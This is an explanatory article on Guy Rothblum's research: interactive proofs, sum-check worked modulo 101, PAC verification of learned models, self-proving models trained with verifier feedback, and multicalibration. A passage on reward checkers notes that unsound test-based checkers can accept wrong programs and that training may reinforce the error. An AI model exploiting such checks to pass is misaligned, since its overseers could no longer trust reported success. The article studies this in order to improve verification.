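# Guy Rothblum on interactive proofs and multicalibration for trustworthy machine learning

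## Rothblum's career and the idea of a proof from an untrusted party

Guy Rothblum is a cryptographer and theoretical computer scientist at Apple. Much of his research concerns how a person can check an answer, or a trained model, from a party they have no reason to trust and that has far more computing power or data. Cryptographers use interactive proofs for this. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker, randomized verifier and tries to convince it that a claim is true. In 2008, Rothblum and two coauthors showed that an efficient prover can give such proofs for a wide range of everyday computations. He later applied the idea to machine learning, where the claim may be about a model's accuracy or the probabilities it assigns to people.

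### Career, aims and work on privacy

Rothblum earned a BA at the Open University of Israel in 1999 and served in the technological research wing of the Israel Defense Forces. According to a Weizmann Institute profile, he finished his MSc at the institute in 2005 and his PhD at MIT in 2009. His master's adviser was the cryptographer Moni Naor, and his doctoral adviser was Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs. He was then a postdoc at Princeton, spent three years at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, and worked at Samsung Research America before joining the Weizmann faculty in October 2016. He has since moved to Apple and presented work at the *Apple Workshop on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

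Rothblum's published views concern guarantees that can be stated exactly and proved. In the Weizmann Institute's *Keeping data private in a public world* (2017), he argued that society should be able to benefit from aggregate data while individuals keep their privacy, and he hoped that theory would supply a rigorous definition of privacy. On the Blavatnik Awards' page *Guy Rothblum*, which marks a prize he won in 2020, he put his aim as a question: can people harness modern computing "without compromising individuals' privacy or control over their data and computations"?

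The interview explains the need for a definition of privacy with a case from the 1990s, when an insurance commission released the hospital records of state employees without names or addresses. A graduate student matched the records against public voter rolls and sent the governor of Massachusetts his own diagnoses and prescriptions. Differential privacy replaces the deletion of names with a mathematical requirement that changing one person's record change the probability of any published result by only a small factor. With Moritz Hardt, Rothblum devised the private multiplicative weights mechanism (2010), which answers long series of statistical questions about one dataset. The algorithm answers from a public estimate of the data and consults the real records for a noisy correction only when the estimate is not accurate enough. A decade later, the Blavatnik Awards still described it as the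 state of the art for large numbers of queries. Also in 2010, he and three coauthors studied privacy under continual observation, where an analyst republishes a statistic as new records arrive. Concentrated differential privacy, which he proposed with Cynthia Dwork in 2016, gives a tighter account of how privacy loss adds up over many analyses. The dblp page *Guy N. Rothblum* also lists papers on obfuscation (hiding how a program works while leaving it usable), on secure computation with hardware that leaks some secret information, and on the Fiat–Shamir method, which removes the interaction from a proof by replacing the verifier's random messages with the output of a hash function.

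### What an interactive proof promises

An interactive proof must satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability, called the soundness error. This probability is over the verifier's coin tosses, so it doesn't depend on an assumption about how often provers lie. Repeating the proof reduces the soundness error. If a cheating prover passes one run with probability 1/2, it passes twenty independent runs with probability of about one in a million.

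Before 2008, researchers mostly studied proofs of claims too hard for anyone to settle efficiently, and they often allowed the honest prover, whom theorists named Merlin, unlimited computing power. A real server that a client rents time on has limited power. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) asked for a prover with realistic limits, called a "muggle" in the paper's subtitle. In the resulting doubly-efficient proofs, the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

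If an efficient prover can settle a claim, an efficient verifier could settle it alone, so the proof is useful only when checking it takes far less work than doing the computation. One of the paper's examples is SETI@home, a project that sends chunks of radio-telescope data to volunteers' computers, where a dishonest volunteer could report that a chunk contains nothing. The suggested precaution at the time was to send each task to several volunteers and assume that most of them answer correctly. An interactive proof works with a single volunteer and doesn't need that assumption.

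### Sum-check, worked modulo 101

The 2008 protocol relies on an older one, sum-check, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. Sum-check lets a verifier confirm the total of a very long sum without adding up the terms. It works because two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree on at most d points. Two different straight lines, for instance, cross at most once. A true polynomial and a false one will therefore almost always differ at a random point, provided there are many points to choose from.

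Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, describes the version for sums over inputs that are each 0 or 1. For a small example that shows every step, let g(x,y) = x + 2xy, with arithmetic modulo 101, so the numbers run from 0 to 100. On the four 0/1 inputs, g takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the prover correctly claims that they sum to 4.

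1. The prover adds up over y only and leaves the first variable open. That gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X, which the prover sends. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and finds 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. Since 4 × 3 = 12, the claim is now that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 12.
3. The prover sends g(3,Y) = 3 + 6Y. The verifier again puts in 0 and 1 and finds 3 + 9 = 12.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 3 + 30 = 33, and the verifier computes g(3,5) = 3 + 30 = 33 without help. The two match, and the verifier accepts.

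Suppose the prover instead claims a total of 5. The true polynomial 4X would fail the first check, because 0 + 4 is not 5, so the prover has to send another polynomial, such as 5X, which passes. The lines 5X and 4X agree only at X = 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover is committed to another false claim. At 3, the prover's claim is 15, but the true value is 12. In the next round the prover needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, such as 3 + 9Y. The verifier picks 5, gets 48 from the prover's line and 33 from g, and rejects.

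In each of the two rounds, only one number out of 101 would have let the cheating prover escape detection, so its total chance was at most 2/101, just under 2%. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of the 2008 paper, gives the general bound as md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest degree in any one of them, and |F| is the number of values available. The verifier must also check that each polynomial has degree at most d. Otherwise the prover could send a high-degree polynomial that passes the sum test and agrees with the true one almost everywhere.

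With two variables nobody saves any work. With thirty, the sum has more than a billion terms, while the verifier reads thirty short polynomials and evaluates g once. (Modulo 101 the bound would then be 30/101, which is why actual protocols use far more numbers.)

### From one sum to a whole computation

In this setting, a circuit is a computation arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of layers. The verifier has the input and receives a claim about the output, but it doesn't have the values in between or enough time to compute them.

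Goldwasser and colleagues work down from the output, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the next. For example, suppose a small circuit has inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3. Two addition gates compute 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 3 = 7, and a multiplication gate on top outputs 35. The middle layer's two values define a line, V(t) = 5 + 2t, which equals 5 at t = 0 and 7 at t = 1. A polynomial like this, which passes through a layer's gate values and continues beyond them, is called the layer's low-degree extension. The prover claims the output is 35 and sends V. The verifier checks that V(0) × V(1) = 35 and picks a random t, say 3. It then checks that V(3) is really 11 by computing it from the inputs, as −2 × (2 + 3) + 3 × (4 + 3) = 11.

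A prover who claimed 36 would need a different line, such as the constant 6, since 6 × 6 = 36. At t = 3 that line gives 6, but the correct value is 11. The line agrees with V only at t = 51.

In a large circuit the last step is too long to do by hand, and this is where sum-check comes in. Write U for the extension of one layer and V for the extension of the layer beneath. Any value of U is a weighted sum over gates g in the upper layer and pairs of gates k, l in the lower one:

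U(z) = Σ w(z,g) · [ add(g,k,l) · (V(k) + V(l)) + mult(g,k,l) · V(k) · V(l) ]

Here w(z,g) is a weight that anyone can compute, and add(g,k,l) is 1 if g adds k and l and 0 otherwise, with mult defined likewise for multiplication. Sum-check reduces the claim about U(z) to claims about V at two random points. The trick with the line then reduces those two claims to one, and the process repeats one layer down. At the bottom, the remaining claim is about the value of the input's extension at one point, which the verifier computes itself.

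The verifier also needs the values of the extended wiring functions, add and mult, at random points, but reading the whole circuit to compute them would take as long as running it. Goldwasser and colleagues handle circuits with a short description, meaning that a program with very little memory can generate them. The prover supplies the wiring values and proves them correct with a smaller instance of the same method. For a circuit with no short description, the verifier can do the heavy computation before the input arrives and keep a brief record. The record can be used for only one proof, because reusing it destroys soundness.

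For a circuit of size S and depth d on n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S, and the number of bits exchanged is d times a power of log S. A computation that splits into many parallel parts has a shallow circuit and can be checked very quickly. Because the verifier's time grows with depth, the verifier may save no time on a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Soundness requires no assumption about a cheating prover's computing power. Earlier schemes by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali covered more computations but needed cryptographic assumptions or an idealized hash function.

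The number of messages also grows with depth. In 2016 Rothblum, his brother Ron and Omer Reingold proved that for a large class of computations a constant number of rounds is enough, however long the computation. This matters to a client that has to wait on the network in each round.

Machine learning computations run on rounded decimals, but the protocol needs exact arithmetic. The usual remedy is to convert everything to whole numbers first, which yields a proof about the rounded computation, not the exact one. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, rebuilt the 2008 protocol so that both parties may round as they go. They set the tolerances for mismatches by working backward from the input layer, so that a cheating prover cannot shrink a large error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Their verifier always accepts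 an honest prover whose output is within a small distance of the exact value, and almost always rejects any output beyond a larger distance. Outputs between the two distances carry no guarantee. The precision they can show to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to depth, so deep computations again require more work.

### Inputs too long to read

The verifiers described so far read their whole input, which is too slow for a very large dataset. Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson (2013) studied interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a small fraction of the input. Such a verifier cannot notice one altered bit among millions, so the soundness requirement is weaker. The verifier must reject inputs that are far from every valid one, but may accept an invalid input that is close to a valid one. The construction works for every computation with a sufficiently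 shallow circuit. It builds on the 2008 protocol, in which the verifier needs the input only to evaluate its extension at a single point.

The honest prover in that work still reads the whole input. *Doubly Sub-linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) lets the prover skip most of the input too, while the verifier reads even less. The results are less general. The main construction handles properties that a program can decide by reading each symbol once, in a fixed order, with a constant amount of memory. The paper also gives separate interactive proofs for the approximate number of ones in a string and for a relaxed version of testing whether a network can be split into two groups with no links within either group.

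### Claims about a population

In machine learning, the subject of a claim is harder to examine directly. Suppose a clinic buys a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. The clinic cares about its future patients, and theorists treat each one, together with their outcome, as a random draw from an unknown distribution. Nobody can observe this distribution directly, so the buyer and seller have only samples from it, which are patients whose outcomes they already know.

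A loss measures how badly a model does on the distribution, for example the probability that it gets a random patient wrong. The clinic can estimate the loss of one fixed model without help. By a standard bound, about 18,000 fresh samples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But if the estimate is 20%, the clinic can't tell from that figure alone whether the seller trained the model carelessly or no one could do better with these patients.

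Theorists therefore judge a model against a hypothesis class, a set of candidate models. Here it might contain every scoring rule that adds up points for age, diagnosis and earlier admissions. Agnostic learning means learning a model nearly as good as the best in the class, without assuming that any member of the class is accurate. If L is the loss and ε the gap one is willing to tolerate, the learner must, with high probability, find a model h such that

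L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε,

where the minimum runs over all h′ in the class. Testing h tells the clinic about the left side only. The right side is a statement about every candidate at once, and PAC verification, an interactive proof that a model is close to the best in its class, exists to check it.

Many models are predictors, functions that assign each individual a probability that some event will happen. No one can check a prediction of 10% against a single patient, who either returns or does not, so the test has to use averages. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people who receive a prediction v, the event happens to about a fraction v. Calibration is a weak requirement. If 10% of all patients return, a predictor that gives everyone 10% is perfectly calibrated, even when the true rate is 5% in one half of the patients and 15% in the other. Multicalibration, which Rothblum and three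 coauthors introduced, requires calibration on every group in a large collection of groups at once. The predictor that gives everyone 10% fails this requirement if the collection includes either half.

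## Proving that a model, or one of its answers, is correct

### Why a faithful training run can still give a poor model

The seller could use the 2008 delegation protocol to prove to the clinic that it ran a certain training program on a certain dataset. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) explains why this isn't enough. The seller may have trained on skewed data, and a delegation proof doesn't check for that. With good data, too, training a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution even if every step runs as prescribed. The clinic needs a proof about how well the model will perform on its future patients, however the seller produced it.

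This would be easy if the clinic knew that some model in the hypothesis class was almost perfect. It could test the seller's model on a modest number of patients and accept it if it was almost perfect too. The number of patients would not depend on the class, whereas learning such a model from scratch takes more samples as the class's VC dimension grows. The VC dimension is the largest number of individuals to whom the models in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

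Usually the clinic has no such knowledge, so it needs a lower bound on the error of every candidate.

In PAC verification, the verifier draws its own samples from the unknown distribution, exchanges messages with the prover, and finally either outputs a model h or rejects. The target is

L(h) ≤ α · min L(h′) + ε.

With α = 1 this is the target of agnostic learning, and with α = 2 the model may have twice the best loss. Completeness means that with an honest prover, the probability that the verifier outputs a model that meets the target is at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that with any prover, the probability that the verifier outputs a model that misses the target is at most δ. As in the 2008 protocol, the honest prover and the verifier must both be efficient. A cheating prover may know the distribution exactly, but it doesn't know which samples the verifier drew.

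### A certificate that no model does much better

The simplest protocol in the paper handles rules with a single cutoff. Suppose each patient has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a rule predicts a return to hospital for every score at or above its cutoff. The seller offers a rule that errs on 18% of patients. To show that no other cutoff does much better, it makes two claims:

- 10% of all patients score below 0.4 and return anyway.
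- 10% of all patients score 0.6 or more and do not return.

A cutoff at or below 0.6 predicts a return for all the high scorers, so it gets the second 10% wrong. A cutoff above 0.6 predicts no return for all the low scorers, so it gets the first 10% wrong. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 10% of patients, so the seller's 18% is less than twice the error of the best cutoff.

The clinic only has to estimate the two groups' shares and the error rate of the seller's rule from its samples. If the best cutoff erred on 5%, two such groups of 10% could not exist, and the clinic would detect the false claim from its samples. Goldwasser and colleagues call the pair of groups a certificate of loss. They prove that an honest prover can always find a certificate for half the true minimum error, so when the best cutoff errs on 20%, there is a certificate for 10%. This is why the protocol guarantees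 only α = 2.

For a single cutoff, the certificate saves no samples, because the clinic could find a good cutoff itself with about as many. It does save samples when a rule combines d cutoffs, for example one for each of d diagnoses. The certificate then lists d pairs of groups, and the verifier tests the whole list at once with an identity tester, a statistical procedure that decides whether samples come from a fully described distribution. For k possible outcomes, the tester needs only about √k samples, because it can use repeated outcomes. Among k equally likely outcomes, repeats start to appear after about √k draws, and they appear sooner if some outcomes are likelier than others.

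Verification therefore takes about √d samples, while learning takes about d. For d = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning to within a factor of two still takes nearly d samples, so the factor of two in the guarantee doesn't explain the saving. Estimating the best loss in the class without a prover also takes nearly d samples.

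### Checking answers to queries

A second protocol helps a verifier whose access to the data is weaker than the prover's. Here a function f gives a label to every string of n bits. The prover can make queries, choosing any string and learning its label, much as a laboratory can choose which experiment to run. The verifier sees only the labels of random strings.

The protocol works for Fourier-sparse functions. A parity indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. A Fourier-sparse function, such as a small decision tree, has only a few nonzero coefficients. The verifier can estimate any one coefficient from random samples by counting how often f agrees with that parity, but there are 2ⁿ parities and it doesn't know which have nonzero coefficients. The Goldreich–Levin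 algorithm can find the large coefficients, but it needs queries.

The verifier therefore runs this algorithm and sends the queries to the prover, in a way that hides some strings whose labels it already knows:

1. It secretly picks one bit position and flips that bit in each of its sample strings. It then sends the prover a description of a larger set that contains the altered strings.
2. For every string in the set and every bit position, the prover reports the label of the string with that bit flipped. Flipping the secret bit a second time restores the original samples, so their labels are among the answers.
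3. The verifier compares those answers with the labels it has, and rejects if any differ.

The prover doesn't know the secret position or which strings are samples, so it can't limit its lies to answers the verifier can't check. A few lies may go undetected in one round, so the verifier repeats the exchange until it would almost certainly detect a harmful number of them. It then uses its own samples to estimate the coefficients of the parities on the resulting list. Extra parities do no harm because their estimated coefficients are near zero. The protocol achieves α = 1, but only when all strings are equally likely and each has one fixed label.

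The claim that a verifier could not learn these functions from random samples alone rests on the learning-parity-with-noise assumption, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a hidden parity from random examples when some of the labels are wrong. Subexponential algorithms that are slower than polynomial time do not contradict this assumption. Kothari and Lin (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, cite one for noisy parities from 2003 that takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT and for every problem that reduces to it in a suitable way, but not necessarily polynomial-time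 ones.

The other result is Anthropic's quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, published in November. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), it affects RingLWE and ModuleLWE, which have an algebraic structure that noisy parities lack. Neither result appears to have led to a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities, so the assumption still stands, though nobody has proved it. If the assumption turned out to be false, the protocol would remain sound, but the verifier would have less need of a prover.

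Verification does not always take fewer samples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of random functions on about d² points, where each function labels exactly half the points 0. Suppose the true label is always 1. The best function is then the one whose 0-labeled points come up least often. To confirm that the prover has found it, the verifier must learn a good deal about how often each point comes up. This takes about d samples, as many as learning does up to a logarithmic factor. The result applies when the verifier has to output a member of the class.

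### Later bounds and protocols

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, showed that the saving is never more than quadratic. For any class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for every distribution with α = 1 needs at least about √d/ε² samples. Their proof takes d points that the class can label in every possible way and compares two situations. In one, every label is a fair coin toss, and no model can beat an error rate of 1/2. In the other, each point's label is slightly more likely to take one value, and the best model does better by ε. A verifier with far fewer than √d samples rarely sees the same point twice, and one label per point looks like a coin toss in both situations. A cheating prover can then behave as if the labels were random.

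The same paper gives a protocol that matches this dependence on d for rules that output yes on a union of d intervals. The protocol achieves α = 1, while the earlier certificate achieved only α = 2. The paper also proposes having the verifier check that a model is about as good as a named algorithm's output would be on average, because many popular training algorithms come with no proof that they find nearly the best model in a class. Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol for this check that covers some algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

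In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) improved the Fourier protocol so that the verifier's sample count no longer grows with n. They also gave protocols for functions that depend on only k of their n inputs, for which about 2ᵏ samples are enough, and for a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn from random samples alone. They showed that if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, a constant number of labeled samples is enough to verify any class of Boolean functions. This model of verification is therefore trivial unless the honest prover has to be efficient. The result doesn't contradict the √d bound, because each input in their setting has one fixed label, while Mutreja and Shafer's hard cases have random labels.

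*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) gives a more general recipe. The prover sends a model together with a full description of the distribution. The verifier checks only that every candidate in the class would have nearly the same error rate on the described distribution as on the real one. If the description passes, the verifier can use it to work out whether the model is nearly the best in the class, without further samples. For unions of k intervals this takes about √k/ε² samples, which is optimal. The recipe also covers unions of k separate rectangles in any fixed number of dimensions, where the count grows roughly as k^(6/7), a much smaller reduction. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover already has a full description of the distribution, and leave open how efficiently it could work from samples.

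Tal Herman and Rothblum studied claims about the data itself rather than a model. A data seller might claim, for example, that a distribution has a certain entropy or contains a certain number of distinct values. In *Verifying the Unseen* (2022), they showed that for a distribution over N possible values, a verifier can check such claims with about √N samples, while estimating the same quantities without a prover takes about N/log N. The method works for any property that doesn't depend on how the values are labeled. The honest prover in that paper needed more than polynomial time, which *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023) reduced to nearly linear in N.

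### Models that prove individual answers

A model can pass PAC verification and still be wrong about the next patient, because the guarantee concerns an average. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), which Rothblum coauthored, gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether 42 is right.

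A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it correct to a fixed verifier. People write the verifier for one kind of question and prove mathematically that it is sound. Soundness protects the user from wrong answers on every question. The model's success rate is an average over questions, and a model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer to a random question with probability at least β.

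Suppose a verifier with a soundness error of 1% accepts a model's answers to 96% of questions. It accepts wrong answers to at most 1% of all questions, so the model answers at least 95% correctly, and at most about one in 96 accepted answers is wrong. This last figure depends on the model's success rate. If a model always answers wrongly, the verifier may still accept 1% of its answers, all of them wrong.

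The paper gives two training methods. One, Transcript Learning, trains a model to imitate the answers and the prover's replies in recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. Developers can collect these records from an efficient honest prover, if they have one. They can also start with a solution and construct a problem that it solves. For example, it is hard to factor p − 1 for a large prime p, but easy to multiply chosen primes together, add 1 and check whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on problems made this way may learn patterns specific to how the problems were generated.

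Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no records. The model answers a question and goes through the proof with a simulated verifier. If the verifier accepts, training makes every token the model produced in that exchange more likely; otherwise it changes nothing. On average, these updates point in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest. RLVF requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so the paper suggests starting with Transcript Learning.

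For Transcript Learning, Amit and colleagues prove a convergence theorem. Let A be the probability that the model reproduces an accepted record exactly, which is never more than its acceptance rate. The theorem assumes that:

- A is a concave function of the model's parameters, so that climbing uphill always leads to the best value;
- the log-probabilities of the model's tokens change at a rate of at most B₁ as the parameters change;
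- some setting of the parameters, of size less than B₂, already achieves A ≥ 1 − ε/2;
- the proof contains at most C tokens.

Then 4C²B₁²B₂²/ε² training samples are enough for an expected acceptance rate of at least 1 − ε. Halving the proof length cuts this bound to a quarter. Concavity generally fails for neural networks, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem doesn't cover the models people actually train. RLVF has no convergence theorem yet.

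### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof is a pair of integers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. Any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair can produce a smaller positive number, and no larger number divides both inputs. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, which means the soundness error is zero.

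Amit and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 pairs that they had kept out of training:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer but no valid proof for 38.5% of pairs. A rejection, then, doesn't show that an answer is wrong. The best method added the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the divisor, to the training records. The resulting models also proved answers for pairs that take more steps than the records showed, so they had learned more than to copy out the algorithm. RLVF was slow: its one run took a month and four days on a single graphics processor, while runs with intermediate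 steps took about 75 minutes each. (The paper's text gives the RLVF result as 79.3%.)

The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs. It does not improve on existing ways to find greatest common divisors, which Euclid's algorithm does quickly without a neural network. The current methods also need a separate model for each kind of question.

### Where a sound verifier exists

Amit and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, implements RLVF with an added term that discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This describes the training step fairly, since in both methods a program checks the model's output and training reinforces what passes. The mathematics of that step shows that training raises the acceptance rate whether or not the checker is sound, but only soundness connects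 acceptance with correctness.

Typical reward checkers have no proof of soundness in this sense. Many compare the model's final answer with a stored one. This works during training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer and therefore no verifier. For programming tasks, the checker often runs a fixed set of tests. If a program fails only on untested inputs, the checker wrongly accepts it with probability 1, and further training may reinforce the mistake.

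Sound verifiers do exist in mathematics. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked by Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A mathematician who distrusts the AI can run the check and accept the theorem without following the argument. They still have to trust Lean's core program and read the formal statement closely enough to be sure it means what they think it means.

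In principle, interactive proofs work well beyond such cases, for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But someone must first define exactly what counts as a correct answer. Nobody has such a definition for a summary, legal advice or a diagnosis, so nobody can prove that a checker for them is sound. Developers can still train a model against human or AI graders, but a high acceptance rate then means only that the graders usually approve. Computation also cannot settle whether the clinic's predictions are right, because each patient's outcome lies in the future.

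## Multicalibration: accurate probabilities for every identifiable group

The protection calibration gives depends on which groups it covers. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed covering every sufficiently large group that a limited computation can pick out.

### Why calibration on a whole group is not enough

Suppose a bank predicts each applicant's chance of repaying a mortgage and lends to anyone above 60%. In one neighborhood, half of the applicants have a 20% chance of repaying and the other half have an 80% chance. The bank predicts 50% for all of them, the neighborhood's average. Like the predictor that gave every patient 10%, this is perfectly calibrated overall, but it denies loans to all the applicants with an 80% chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this can happen without malice.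 A learning algorithm that maximizes the bank's returns may concentrate on richer areas, where the potential returns are higher, and predict only an average elsewhere.

Calibration on every possible group would prevent this, but no one can achieve it. One possible group is exactly the people who will repay, and the bank would have to foresee every outcome to be right about that group. The paper gives the example of an auditor who looks at the outcomes afterward and finds a set of people who did better than the bank predicted. The bank may have overlooked them, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore proposes holding the learner responsible for a group only if someone could have identified it efficiently from the data available beforehand.

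To state this exactly, let xᵢ be the prediction for person i, and let pᵢ be the true probability given everything the algorithm knows about them. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after leaving out at most a fraction α of S, every predicted value v satisfies

|v − average of pᵢ over the people in S with xᵢ = v| ≤ α.

A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. The groups can overlap. C might contain every group defined by four yes-or-no attributes, such as renters under 30 with a degree and no car. With 100 attributes to choose from, there are about 63 million such groups. The theorems also require each group to make up at least a fraction γ of the population, because a sample holds little information about tiny groups.

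A weaker requirement, now usually called multiaccuracy, is that the average prediction in each group be close to the average outcome. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, a predictor that assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the other half meets this requirement. It isn't calibrated, because only about half of the people assigned 100% repay.

### Finding and correcting a group

The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone. It then looks for a group in C and a value v such that the people in the group with predictions near v have an average outcome noticeably different from v. If it finds such people, it shifts their predictions by the difference, and it repeats this search until it finds no more.

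Suppose C contains both the bank's neighborhood as a whole and the second half of its applicants, whose true repayment rate is 0.8. The audit finds that the second half repays more often than predicted and raises their predictions from 0.5 to 0.8. That leaves only the first half at 0.5, though their true rate is 0.2. The check on the whole neighborhood finds this error even if C doesn't list the first half as a group.

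| | First half (true rate 0.2) | Second half (true rate 0.8) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| After one correction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| After two corrections | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Squared error here means the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. Shifting the predictions for a fraction β of the population by d, so that their average matches the true average for that fraction, lowers this error by βd². The first correction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.

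Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. Suppose the algorithm only corrects sets that make up at least 1% of the population and are off by at least 0.1. Each correction then lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the initial error is at most 0.25, so the algorithm makes at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups C contains. The actual algorithm uses estimated averages, which makes each correction slightly less effective. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/(α⁴γ).

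The same argument limits the size of the final predictor. Each correction adds one short rule, which changes the prediction by a set amount for people who belong to a particular group and currently have a particular prediction. So a small multicalibrated predictor exists even when the true probabilities follow no simple pattern, as long as membership in each group is easy to compute.

### Asking the same data many questions

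The bank has to estimate the true rates from a sample of past applicants. If it checks millions of groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance. Standard sampling bounds allow for this when the analyst chooses all the questions before looking at the data. That isn't possible here because each correction changes who has which prediction, so the next question depends on earlier answers from the same sample. The algorithm could therefore correct for chance patterns in the sample.

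Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would solve the problem, but a straightforward analysis gives a sample count that grows as 1/(α⁶γ⁶). The algorithm instead accesses the data through an intermediary. It submits its current average for a set of people, and the intermediary either confirms that the average is close enough or returns a noisy estimate of the right value. Rothblum's earlier private multiplicative weights mechanism can give these replies with differential privacy, so that no single record affects them much. Known theorems guarantee that such differentially private replies are accurate for the population as well as the sample. The mechanism's data requirement depends mainly on the number of noisy estimates, which the squared-error argument keeps small.

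The resulting sample bound is proportional to

log|C| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)),

where |C| is the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it.

### Computing time and accuracy

Searching for a violation is harder. The basic algorithm may have to check all 63 million groups, and its running time grows in proportion to |C|. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that whether a faster search exists depends on a problem called weak agnostic learning. Each person has a label between −1 and 1, and a group in C correlates with the labels if its members tend to have higher labels than everyone else. If some group's correlation exceeds a threshold ρ, a weak agnostic learner must return a function whose correlation exceeds a smaller threshold τ. The function doesn't have to describe a group in C.

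A multicalibration algorithm can use such a learner by taking everyone with predictions near v and labeling each person with the prediction minus the outcome. If a group is miscalibrated, membership in it correlates with these labels, so the learner returns a function that also correlates with them. Shifting the predictions against that function lowers the squared error. Conversely, given any labels, an algorithm can fit a multicalibrated predictor to them and return its sign, which meets the weak learner's requirement. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors in 1/α and 1/γ.

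Under cryptographic assumptions, multicalibration on certain collections C takes at least about |C|ᵗ time for some constant t > 0. This is exponential in log|C|, the number of bits needed to name a group, so the bound requires assuming that some cryptographic functions take exponential time to break. The more common assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists is enough to rule out a method whose time is always polynomial in log|C|.

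A predictor can be multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. For any set of existing predictors, some α-multicalibrated predictor has a squared error less than 6α above that of the best one in the set. The proof adds new groups, each made up of people to whom an existing predictor gives about the same value. It also shows that if recalibration changes the predictions a great deal, most of the change is an improvement.

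These are worst-case guarantees. With α = 0.01, they allow a loss of 0.06, which is two-thirds of the starting error in the bank example. A smaller α would make the loss negligible but increase the sample bound, which already contains a factor of 10¹¹ at α = 0.01.

### How many samples are necessary

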